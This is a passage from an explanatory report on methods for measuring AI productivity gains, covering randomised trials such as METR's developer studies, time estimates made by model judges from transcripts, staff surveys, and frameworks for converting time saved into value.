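With σ = 0.6, τ = 0.4 and 20 tasks per person, detecting a 10% change in time takes about 60 people if the trial randomises tasks and about 610 if it randomises people. Giving each person more tasks hardly helps the second design, because it doesn't reduce τ, the variation between people.

Randomly assigning tasks works only if one task doesn't affect the next. A programmer who uses AI on Monday to understand unfamiliar code will work faster on Tuesday's task without AI, and the trial will understate the benefit. Randomly assigning people avoids this and can also capture effects that build up over months, such as practice with the tool. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* reports a trial, run over several quarters in 2024 and 2025, in which a large technology firm randomly gave some of its sales and support staff a set of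 AI tools and left the rest without them.

Colleagues also affect each other. A support agent may pass on the assistant's answers to a colleague, and a programmer who writes code faster may leave others with more to review. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the unit of assignment to match how effects spread, which may mean assigning whole teams. This reduces the trial's statistical power, since a firm with 12 teams has only six in each group, however many people work in them. The paper also recommends monitoring whether people in the comparison group use AI anyway, and keeping the same model version throughout.

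### Fixed tasks or the participants' own

If everyone does the same tasks, researchers can compare results directly and make sure neither side gets harder work. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), 21 professionals each did the same eight office tasks in random order, four with the assistant and four without. About half of them had the assistant for each task, so differences between tasks and between people cancelled out.

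In trials that use a fixed task, researchers may choose one that suits AI. In a 2023 trial by Peng and colleagues, developers wrote a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot took 56% less time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of what the model saw in training. A more realistic task can reduce the problem. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers did one complex task of the kind large companies need, and those given three AI features took about 21% less time, with a wide margin of error.

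Participants' own tasks are realistic by definition, and participants already know the background, as they would at work. But they choose which tasks to submit, and they usually do each task only once, so nobody sees how long it would have taken under the other condition. They also have to define each task before the coin toss that decides whether they can use AI for it. Otherwise AI could change how they divide up the work, and a programmer who splits one change into three would seem to have tripled her output.

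### When the clock stops

A trial can stop the clock when the participant says the work is done or when someone has checked it. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 50 designers and 50 product managers access to Figma Make, which turns typed requests into interactive designs. Participants made three edits to a mock social media app, and a moderator stopped the timer only after confirming that the design matched a target picture. A moderator can't watch people do their own work for weeks, so trials of that kind usually rely on participants' reports of their hours, ideally checked against screen recordings.

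Even a finished task may contain mistakes, and skipping the checks is an easy way to work faster. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends that an auditor who doesn't know which work used AI check the results from both sides. If the assistant saves t minutes per task and adds d errors per task, it is worth using only when

cost of an error, in minutes < t / d

An assistant that saves 18 minutes per task but adds three errors per hundred tasks saves time overall if fixing an error takes less than 600 minutes. In a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants did a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting took 26.2 minutes, 30% less, and got it right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that GPT-4 saved time overall only if fixing a wrong answer took less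 than about 47 minutes, which is longer than doing the whole task without AI.

Unfinished work can distort the result in either direction. Stewart and colleagues found that people with Figma Make took about 20% less time, but only among those who completed the tasks, and AI can change who completes them. Suppose ten people with AI and ten without it each have an hour to do a task. Without AI, the six fastest finish in 40 minutes on average and the other four run out of time. With AI, the six fastest average 32 minutes and the other four now finish in 55. The average among finishers rises from 40 to 41 minutes, so AI seems to have slowed people down although it helped everyone. Counting each unfinished attempt as 60 minutes raises the average without AI to 48, which means AI saved at least 14% of the time.

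In Stewart and colleagues' trial, the product managers gained most, and the designers' overall saving was not statistically significant. The four researchers work for Figma, although an outside firm, MeasuringU, recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

### METR's 2025 trial

In the best-known trial of time saved, Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks of up to two hours that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to allow or forbid AI on each task.

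When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it was forbidden, they could not use generative AI at all. They earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including time on fixes after another developer reviewed the code.

They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the forecasts. The researchers adjusted for this by fitting

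log(time) = a + b × (AI allowed) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

where e^b − 1 is the proportional change in time, here 0.19.

Other reasonable calculations give different figures. Lijo found that total hours rose by 24%, because AI tasks varied more in length and the longest ones count for more in a total. With a method designed for trials with few participants, the interval around the 19% just includes zero. Lijo also calculated that a trial of this size could reliably detect only a change of about 25% or more, and that detecting 10% would take about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers. Significant effects found in small trials tend to be overestimates. An average also doesn't show how often AI helped, and these data are compatible with AI having sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

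Becker and colleagues' checks make it unlikely that the slowdown came from cheating or bad records. Developers used AI in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, and didn't use it in about 16% of recordings of tasks where it was allowed. The slowdown was 25% when tasks were timed from the recordings and 24% when the same tasks were timed from the developers' own reports. Some work never reached review, but the estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% even under extreme assumptions about how much fixing that work would have needed.

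The recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. Developers spent less time writing code and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an attempt with the AI that he then threw away. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they knew best. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking lines an older system still needed.

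The evidence that practice with Cursor might help did not hold up after publication. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours with the tool had saved about 25% of his time. A second developer later said that he had also used it for more than 50 hours but had misreported this, and adding his tasks brought the combined saving to roughly zero.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating the people, the kind of AI access, the comparison and the period in every claim. For this trial, the full claim is that between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers working on large projects they knew well took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time than when they could not. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other developers or later models. Models have improved so much since the trial that the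 result is poor evidence about the tools in use at the end of 2026.

### What the developers believed

The trial's more lasting result may be about the developers' beliefs. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning who were shown the trial's design had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though the tasks they expected to be long did tend to take longer.

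METR's developers may have confused effort with time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), an experiment with 24 short tasks, AI reduced mental effort on 17 of them but slowed people down on five, including naming the colour made by mixing black and white paint. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI felt easier, and 69% of the group kept using Cursor after the trial. Less effort is a benefit, but a trial that records only time won't measure it.

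People sometimes underestimate the time they save. In Peng and colleagues' Copilot trial, participants thought the tool had raised their productivity by about 35%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* notes that the measured gain was larger. A buyer therefore can't correct employees' estimates by subtracting a standard amount.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

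METR started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out many steps of a task on their own. According to METR (2026), the trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. A negative number in the results means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
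|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's February 2026 announcement described these results as "a speedup of -18%" and of −4%, which could be misread as slowdowns. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, criticises people who cited the follow-up as showing an 18% productivity boost. Both new intervals include zero, and an 18% cut in time would mean working 22% faster.

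METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept random assignment.

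A trial can miss most of a real saving if participants withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose 100 tasks would each take two hours without AI. With AI, 70 of them take 1.8 hours each and the other 30 take 0.4 hours each. If participants withhold those 30, the trial measures a saving of 10%, while the saving across all 100 tasks is 31%.

| Tasks submitted to the trial | Total hours without AI | Total hours with AI | Measured saving |
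|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 200 | 138 | 31% |
| 85 (half of the 30 withheld) | 170 | 132 | 22% |
| 70 (all 30 withheld) | 140 | 126 | 10% |

The coin toss is fair in all three rows, and the 10% is correct for the 70 tasks but not for the developers' work as a whole. A larger trial would only estimate the same figure more precisely.

Tasks that people submit and then abandon can cause a similar error. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose 50 tasks are assigned to be done without AI, and ten need six hours while the rest need two, for an average of 2.8 hours. An assistant that saves 30% would bring the average down to 1.96 hours on a matching set of tasks. If developers abandon the ten long tasks only when they can't use AI, the average without AI falls to 2 hours and the saving appears to be 2%.

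Agents also make time harder to record. While an agent worked on one task, developers often started another, and some struggled to say how long each had taken. Logging the same hour against both tasks counts it twice. METR adds that AI changed which tasks people attempted, which affects the value of the work as well as its speed.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was likely speeding these developers up by early 2026. A larger true saving is plausible, since most of these problems hide savings, but the data can't show how large it was. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's re-analysis, estimated a saving of 6% across all the developers, with 12% on tasks where they had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest.

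That difference only weakly supports METR's explanation, since TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger gap. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those that gained most, which gave a saving of about 20%. This was a deliberately high guess, but it could still be too low if the missing tasks were like the one that AI would cut from twenty hours to two.

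### Trials before agents

Most of the widely cited trials are older than METR's and tested chat assistants or code completion. They also reported different quantities, so the last column of the table converts each result into the time saved per piece of work, assuming that people's hours stayed the same. For example, a 15% rise in output per hour is a time saving of about 13%.

| Work | People | Reported result | Time saved per piece of work |
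|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 agents | About 15% more issues resolved per hour | 13% |
| Professional writing | 453 graduates | 40% less time, 18% higher quality | 40% |
| Software at three companies | 4,867 developers | 26% more completed tasks | 21% |

The customer support result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which wasn't strictly a randomised trial. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers compared agents who already had it with agents who didn't yet (AI Native Landscape). That comparison is sound only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Most of the gain went to newer and less skilled agents. With the assistant, agents two months into the job performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the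 quality of their work fell slightly.

*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports that ChatGPT cut the time people spent on writing tasks by 40% and improved the quality of their work, so there was no trade-off between time and quality. Weaker writers gained the most. Two weeks after the trial, people who had used ChatGPT in it were twice as likely as the others to be using it in their jobs, and two months after the trial they were 1.6 times as likely. That suggests they found it useful for real work, although the 40% applies to short exercises that the researchers set.

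*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that the software figure combines field experiments by Cui and colleagues at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. These large trials cover ordinary work, but they count completed tasks, which people can split or pad. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) lists increases in weekly pull requests (proposed code changes) of 13% to 22% at Microsoft and about 8% at Accenture, so the same tool, measured in the same way, gave quite different results at the two firms.

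In all three settings, less experienced people gained most, which may be one reason METR found no saving among developers who knew their projects thoroughly. People who gain from using AI haven't necessarily learned anything. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that AI narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education, but the gap remained when everyone did a follow-up exercise without AI.

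### Trials with agents in 2026

No published trial of agents has yet combined a large sample, realistic work and a check on quality. METR's follow-up is the largest trial in which people did their own work. Stewart and colleagues' trial is better controlled, but its participants made small edits to someone else's design.

Two smaller studies had conflicting results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five researchers tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, and working with an agent made them faster and helped them get past obstacles. All five were co-authors of the study and knew when they had the agent, and there was no answer key for checking the reproductions. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a robotics company worked with and without a coding agent on two days. On the first day, the agent didn't help them work faster on any task.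 The team lead rated their code lower when they used the agent, with averages of 1.7 against 2.3 for whether it worked and 2.1 against 2.8 for how readable it was. Both studies are too small to support general conclusions about agents, but the second shows why a trial should grade the work as well as time it.

Companies are also running larger experiments. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, registered for February 2026, compares agents that draw on employees' local knowledge, a centrally built agent, and Microsoft's standard Copilot. This design can show which kind of AI a firm should provide, but not how much time any of them saves compared with no AI.

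### Designs that people will accept

METR has proposed six ways forward. Two of them, questionnaires and records of how people use AI, don't need random assignment but have their own estimation problems. A third is to test how well agents do tasks alone. This avoids the problem of people refusing to take part, but it measures capability and leaves out the user. The other three keep random assignment.

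| Design | What it solves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or abandon tasks | More money per hour, and little time for people to learn the tools |
| Fixed tasks | Nobody can withhold the tasks that AI helps with most | Less realistic work, and people who refuse to go without AI are still missing |
| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for everything | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse, and the trial needs many more participants |

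Raising pay from $50 to $150 an hour would add $228,000 to the cost of a trial in which 57 developers each worked 40 hours. That could be a good use of money if it brought back the people and tasks that the $50 trial lost, because more data from the remaining ones would not replace them.

Another option, which isn't on METR's list, is to let everyone use AI and randomly encourage some people to use it more. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, a trial that began at a large consulting firm in July 2026 and will run for a year, half of the employees receive recognition and other rewards for the AI agents they build. Nobody has to give up AI. If encouragement affects work only by increasing the use of AI, then

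time saved by AI = difference in average time / difference in share using AI

Suppose 60% of the encouraged employees build an agent, compared with 30% of the others, and the encouraged group takes 3% less time on average. The people persuaded by the encouragement then save an average of 3% / 0.3, or 10%. Dividing by 0.3 makes the margin of error over three times as large, so the trial needs about 11 times as many people as one in which everybody follows their assignment. It also can't measure the saving for enthusiasts who would have built an agent anyway, who are the people most likely to refuse METR's coin toss.

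## Estimating time saved from logs and surveys

A trial needs a comparison group, but many people now refuse to work without AI. One solution is to give the comparison group an older model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed factor of 1.8. This comparison doesn't show how much time either model saves over working without AI. To estimate that without a trial, researchers use logs of people's work with AI or ask the people themselves.

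With logs, a model judge reads the record of a task and estimates how long a skilled person would have needed to do it without AI. The researcher then divides that estimate by the time people spent with AI:

speed factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

If the judge thinks a tax return would have taken a preparer three hours by hand, and she spent 45 minutes on it with an assistant, the speed factor is 4 and the time saving is 75%. Any error in the judge's three-hour guess carries over into both figures.

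### Anthropic's 100,000 conversations

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) applied this method to 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. One prompt asked Claude how many hours a competent professional with the right skills, background information and tools would need for the work in the transcript. Another asked how many minutes the user had spent, allowing for typing, reading, thinking and checking. Anthropic didn't time anyone, so both numbers in the ratio are Claude's estimates.

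Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI and that people saved about 80% of that time. The saving ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. Randomised trials had found smaller savings, with results ranging from a 56% saving to a slowdown.

Anthropic ran two tests of Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI. The first ran differently worded versions of the prompt on 1,800 conversations. The estimates agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The second test used 1,000 tickets, which are short descriptions of a bug or feature, from open-source software projects. Developers had estimated how long each ticket would take and later recorded the actual time.

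| Agreement with recorded times | Rank correlation | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own estimates | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the tasks in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Claude came close to the developers on this measure, although it saw only a ticket's title and description and they knew the code. But a judge that estimated twice the true time for every task would still rank the tasks perfectly. If a task really takes 45 minutes by hand and the user spends 18, the saving is 60%, but a judge that estimates 90 minutes by hand would report 80%. The test also covered only software work and didn't check Claude's estimates of how long users spent.

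Claude overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones, which can reverse a comparison of the time saved on each. Suppose a user spends 6 minutes on a task that would take 15 by hand, and Claude estimates 30. The true saving is 60%, but the estimated saving is 80%. Another user spends an hour on a four-hour task that Claude estimates at two hours, so a true saving of 75% appears as 50%. A company comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the assistant helps more with short tasks.

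### What a transcript leaves out

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see the time people spend checking and finishing work after the conversation. Lijo imagines two analysts who use a model to draft a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and hands it over after six minutes. If the first analyst did her checking outside the chat, the two transcripts could be identical, and a judge would estimate the same time saving for both. If that estimate were 80%, adding her extra 28 minutes would cut it to about 49%.

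The estimate also assumed that Claude's work was usable. In the January edition of its economic index, Anthropic (2026) added an estimated success rate, which was 67% for Claude.ai. Suppose people spend 18 minutes with Claude on each of 100 tasks that would take 90 minutes without it, and then redo the 33 failures themselves. They spend 4,770 minutes instead of 9,000, a saving of 47%. This underestimates the saving if they can use parts of the failed attempts.

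Comparing users' times with professionals' can understate the benefit. An accountant might answer a question about home-office deductions in five minutes, while a filer might need an evening. If the filer gets the answer from Claude in ten minutes, comparing that with the accountant's five shows a slowdown, even though the filer saved most of an evening.

### METR's coding transcripts

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR published a version of the method for coding agents. She calculated a speed factor for each person's work each day, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January.

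1. GPT-4o summarised what the agent did but left its code changes intact.
2. GPT-5 identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results. Failed and abandoned requests counted as zero, as did setting up agents and fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.
3. Deng counted the 10-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many agents the person was running.
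4. She divided the estimated time by the counted time.

Someone who typed messages at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:34 would be credited with two ten-minute windows, or 20 minutes of work. If she spent the gap reading the agent's code, she worked for 40 minutes, and her estimated speed factor is twice as high as it should be.

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13, which correspond to time savings of 33% and 92%. The person with the highest factor kept more than two agents running on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trials had developers work on one task at a time, so their results may not include some of the benefit of running agents in parallel.

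Deng checked the judge against 34 estimates by METR staff, 26 of which were for their own transcripts. The judge was typically within a factor of two to three, and the correlation of logarithms was 0.83. Claude's correlation on the software tickets was only 0.46, but here the judge had the whole transcript, and Deng compared it with people's guesses, not with recorded hours. The judge's errors on single tasks probably didn't cancel out over a month, because it gave a longer time than the person did in most of the 34 cases.

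### Why the result is an upper bound

Deng calls her factors a soft upper bound on how much more productive her colleagues became, partly because the judge's time estimates were too long. The judge tended to count a request as successful if the user left without complaining, and it based its estimates on a generic experienced engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and do quickly. Deng also asked several colleagues at the end of the day how many times faster they had worked with Claude Code, and every answer was below the judge's central estimate for that person.

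People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In the sample Deng used to check the judge, one colleague said that about three and a half of eight code changes wouldn't have happened without AI. Those changes made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand, but that time wasn't saved, because the colleague wouldn't have spent it on them.

Finally, the transcripts cover only the part of the day that people spend with the agent. Deng gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude Code for four hours at four times the usual speed and spends four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. Measured in hours of unaided work, the day's output is

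(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 20 / 8 = 2.5 times

a normal day's, not 4 times. Even 2.5 assumes that the researcher fills all the time saved with more coding that is just as valuable. If she had only four hours' worth of coding to do, she would finish it in one hour and the whole day's work in five instead of eight, which is 1.6 times as fast.

Deng calls the bound soft because a person's overall gain could exceed the factor for coding, for example if chat assistants sped up other work even more. She thinks this is unlikely for the seven people she studied.

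### Epoch AI's analysis of Codex

Researchers can use public code to apply the method to people whose transcripts are private to their company. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the finished changes in its public repository. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how long every change would have taken one experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then divided those hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved work on the change.

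Epoch had no record of how long anyone worked, so it couldn't calculate a speed factor. Instead, it counted the days on which a contributor finished work that would have taken an unaided engineer at least 24 hours, since nobody could do that in a day without help.

| Quarter | Days of work in the data | Days worth 12 hours or more | Days worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
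| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The headline comparison is between 2% and 8%, but the 2% is only two days out of 101. The share was lower in the next two quarters, and most of the growth came in 2026.

The three judges ranked the changes almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The share of days above 24 hours therefore depends heavily on the judge. If a different judge gave estimates half as long, a 30-hour day would become a 15-hour day and drop out of the last column. The upward trend is more reliable, provided the judges didn't overestimate the time for recent code more than for older code. The dates may also be wrong, because an engineer who worked for three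 days but saved the result once would seem to have done it all in one day.

Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The amount of code alone is even weaker evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that an eightfold rise in the code each Anthropic contributor merged per day implies that researchers there produce more than twice as much, but others at METR disagree.

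### METR's survey of technical workers

Surveying people takes less work than analysing their transcripts and covers work that leaves no log. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. On three other questions, about how much more value people produced, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

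METR had expected the answers about speed to be higher. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of her week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't affect the rest of her work. Her speed factor for the week is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

although the website may matter little to her project. She could truthfully report that the week's tasks would have taken almost four times as long without AI, even if she would never have built the site by hand.

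The answers about value may also be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR leans towards this explanation, but its staff may have overcorrected or may do work that AI helps with less. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains.

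Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. Respondents may be unusually keen on AI or unusually interested in the question. METR paid about 70% of them, an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some people with weaker opinions.

### Wording the questions and choosing whom to ask

Survey questions about time saved need to specify which tasks they cover. "How much faster are you with AI?" could refer to the tasks people did with AI or the tasks they would have done without it, and the first reading inflates the answer. METR tried to avoid this problem by asking about value in three ways.

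| Question | Weakness |
|---|---|
| How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's? | People have to imagine a month with a different set of tasks |
| How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you? | Several people lose time coordinating, so the answer could be too high |
| What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI? | People may not treat it as the reverse of the first question |

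Someone who would have needed two months should answer "half" to the last question, but METR found a meaningful gap between people's answers to the two questions. Asking for the same quantity in more than one way at least shows how consistent people's answers are. METR also used such checks to remove ten respondents whose answers contradicted each other or looked careless.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff illustrate other problems. Anthropic (2025) asked 132 engineers and researchers about their work in August 2025, and they reported an average productivity gain of 50%, up from 20% a year earlier. They had to recall the earlier figure. The survey wasn't anonymous, so some may have been reluctant to criticise their employer's product, and the response rate among those the researchers messaged directly was only 31%. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered bands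 such as 20–40% for the share of work involving AI, so a person whose share rose from 22% to 38% would have given the same answer both times.

METR (2026) reviewed another staff survey, which Anthropic had cited in a risk report, and objected to its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as negative. METR says two of Anthropic's surveys had fewer than 20 people, and in a survey that small, one such mistake moves the result by more than five percentage points.

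METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers as well as, or in preference to, the people doing the work. Managers see what a team delivers and often decide whether to keep paying for the tools. But a manager who chose the assistant has a reason to think it works, and may not notice the evenings staff spend correcting its output. It seems better to ask both managers and staff and compare their answers.

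A tax firm could ask its preparers, "How many hours would the returns you finished last week have taken with your usual software but no AI assistant?" This wording specifies the tasks, the period and the alternative, and preparers answer with a number instead of choosing a range. The firm should also ask which of the week's other jobs they would have skipped without AI. It should send both questions to a random sample of preparers, including those who have stopped using the assistant, and keep the answers anonymous.

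### What self-reports are still good for

Self-reports are poor evidence of how much time AI saves. They are more useful for tracking change, if the same people answer the same question each time and their bias stays roughly constant. METR's respondents put the value of their work at 1.3 times what it would have been without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, but they gave both answers in the same sitting. METR wants to repeat the survey with the same people, which would also show whether their forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027 matches what they report then.

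Survey results also depend on how well informed the respondents are. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a reported fourfold gain from one of Anthropic's models. Its author believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would estimate an acceleration closer to 1.5 times, but still considers careful surveys of staff and managers one of the best ways to measure it.

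Surveys can also supply facts that logs lack. Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of their work with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. Some of them also spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to debug and clean up its code. Anthropic added a user survey to its economic index in April 2026 because it lacked information on what happened outside people's sessions with Claude.

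A firm can use such answers to correct its log-based estimates. For example, the preparer's return would have taken three hours by hand and took 45 minutes with the assistant, a speed factor of 4. If a two-week diary shows that preparers spend another 25 minutes per return checking figures after they close the chat, the time with AI is 70 minutes and the factor falls to 2.6. People are more likely to be accurate about checking time they record the same day than about how long last month's work would have taken without AI.

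## Turning time saved into value

A tax preparer who finishes a return in 70 minutes instead of three hours saves 110 minutes, and the value of that time depends on how she uses it. If clients are waiting, she can prepare another return for another fee. Otherwise, she may write each client a tailored letter, which she never bothered to do when it took an hour. People shift time towards tasks that AI makes quick, so adding up the hours saved on everything they now do can exaggerate how much better off they are.

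In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported that, for most kinds of work, they were spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Anthropic could not tell where the saved hours went.

### Three kinds of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's speed or the value of what they produce. People often give it as a percentage increase, so a factor of 1.33 becomes 33%. In May 2026 METR distinguished three versions. The first is the speedup on "old tasks", which a person would do in a typical day without AI. The second is the speedup on "new tasks", which the same person chooses once AI is available. The third compares the value of the work done in those two days.

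Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the formulas. Let t⁰ be the time a task takes without AI and t¹ the time it takes with AI. Let x⁰ be how many of each task the person does before AI, x¹ how many after, and u the value of the whole day's work. Adding up over all tasks,

uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

uplift in value = u(x¹) / u(x⁰)

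METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now finishes eight pull requests. Suppose the value of her day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, which rewards balance.

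| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| Value of the day | √(4 × 4) = 4 | √(4 × 8) = 5.66 | 41% |
| New tasks (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

The three figures are fairly close because the speed-up is modest. In METR's second case, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. In a ten-hour day the engineer used to finish five documents and one pull request, and now she finishes five of each.

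| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (5 documents, 1 pull request) | 10 hours | 6 hours | 67% |
| Value of the day | √(5 × 1) = 2.24 | √(5 × 5) = 5 | 124% |
| New tasks (5 documents, 5 pull requests) | 30 hours | 10 hours | 200% |

A speed factor taken from her transcripts alone would be higher still, at 5, because they leave out the documents.

Value lies between the other two, as the first example shows. With AI, the engineer could do her old tasks in six hours, so in eight hours she could do a third more of each and produce a third more value. She chose a different mix, which must be worth at least as much to her, so value rose by at least 33%. Her new tasks would have taken 12 hours by hand, so before AI she could have done two-thirds of each in eight hours, for two-thirds of the new value. She preferred her old mix, so it must have been worth at least two-thirds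 as much as the new one, and value rose by at most 50%.

The argument requires that the person has a fixed number of hours, that AI makes no task slower, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. She also has to choose the most valuable mix of tasks both with and without AI. Economists have used the same reasoning since the 1920s to bound how much better off shoppers are when prices fall.

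Unlike profit, value often has no natural unit. In such cases, Cunningham and Whitfill define value uplift as the time a person would need without AI to produce equally valuable work, divided by the time they take with AI. Without AI, the engineer in the first example would need 11.3 hours to match the value of her eight-hour day with it. METR (2026) asked technical workers the same question, in months, and their estimates were lower for value than for speed, as the theory predicts.

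### Cadillac tasks

New-task uplift exaggerates value most when people take up tasks they never did before. Cunningham and Whitfill explain this with a demand curve, which plots the number of times a person does a task against the time it takes. The curve slopes down because people do less of what takes longer. When AI cuts the time, the gain in value is the area under the curve between the new time and the old one. Multiplying the minutes saved per task by the old number of tasks understates this gain because it leaves out the extra tasks, while multiplying by the new number overstates it because it credits every extra task with the full saving.

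Suppose a letter takes the preparer 60 minutes by hand and 5 with the assistant, and she goes from writing none to writing 20 a week. By the new-task method, she saves 20 × 55 = 1,100 minutes, or more than 18 hours a week. But if she would have started writing letters only once they took 10 minutes or less, then no letter is worth more than 10 minutes of her time, and her gain is at most 20 × (10 − 5) = 100 minutes a week.

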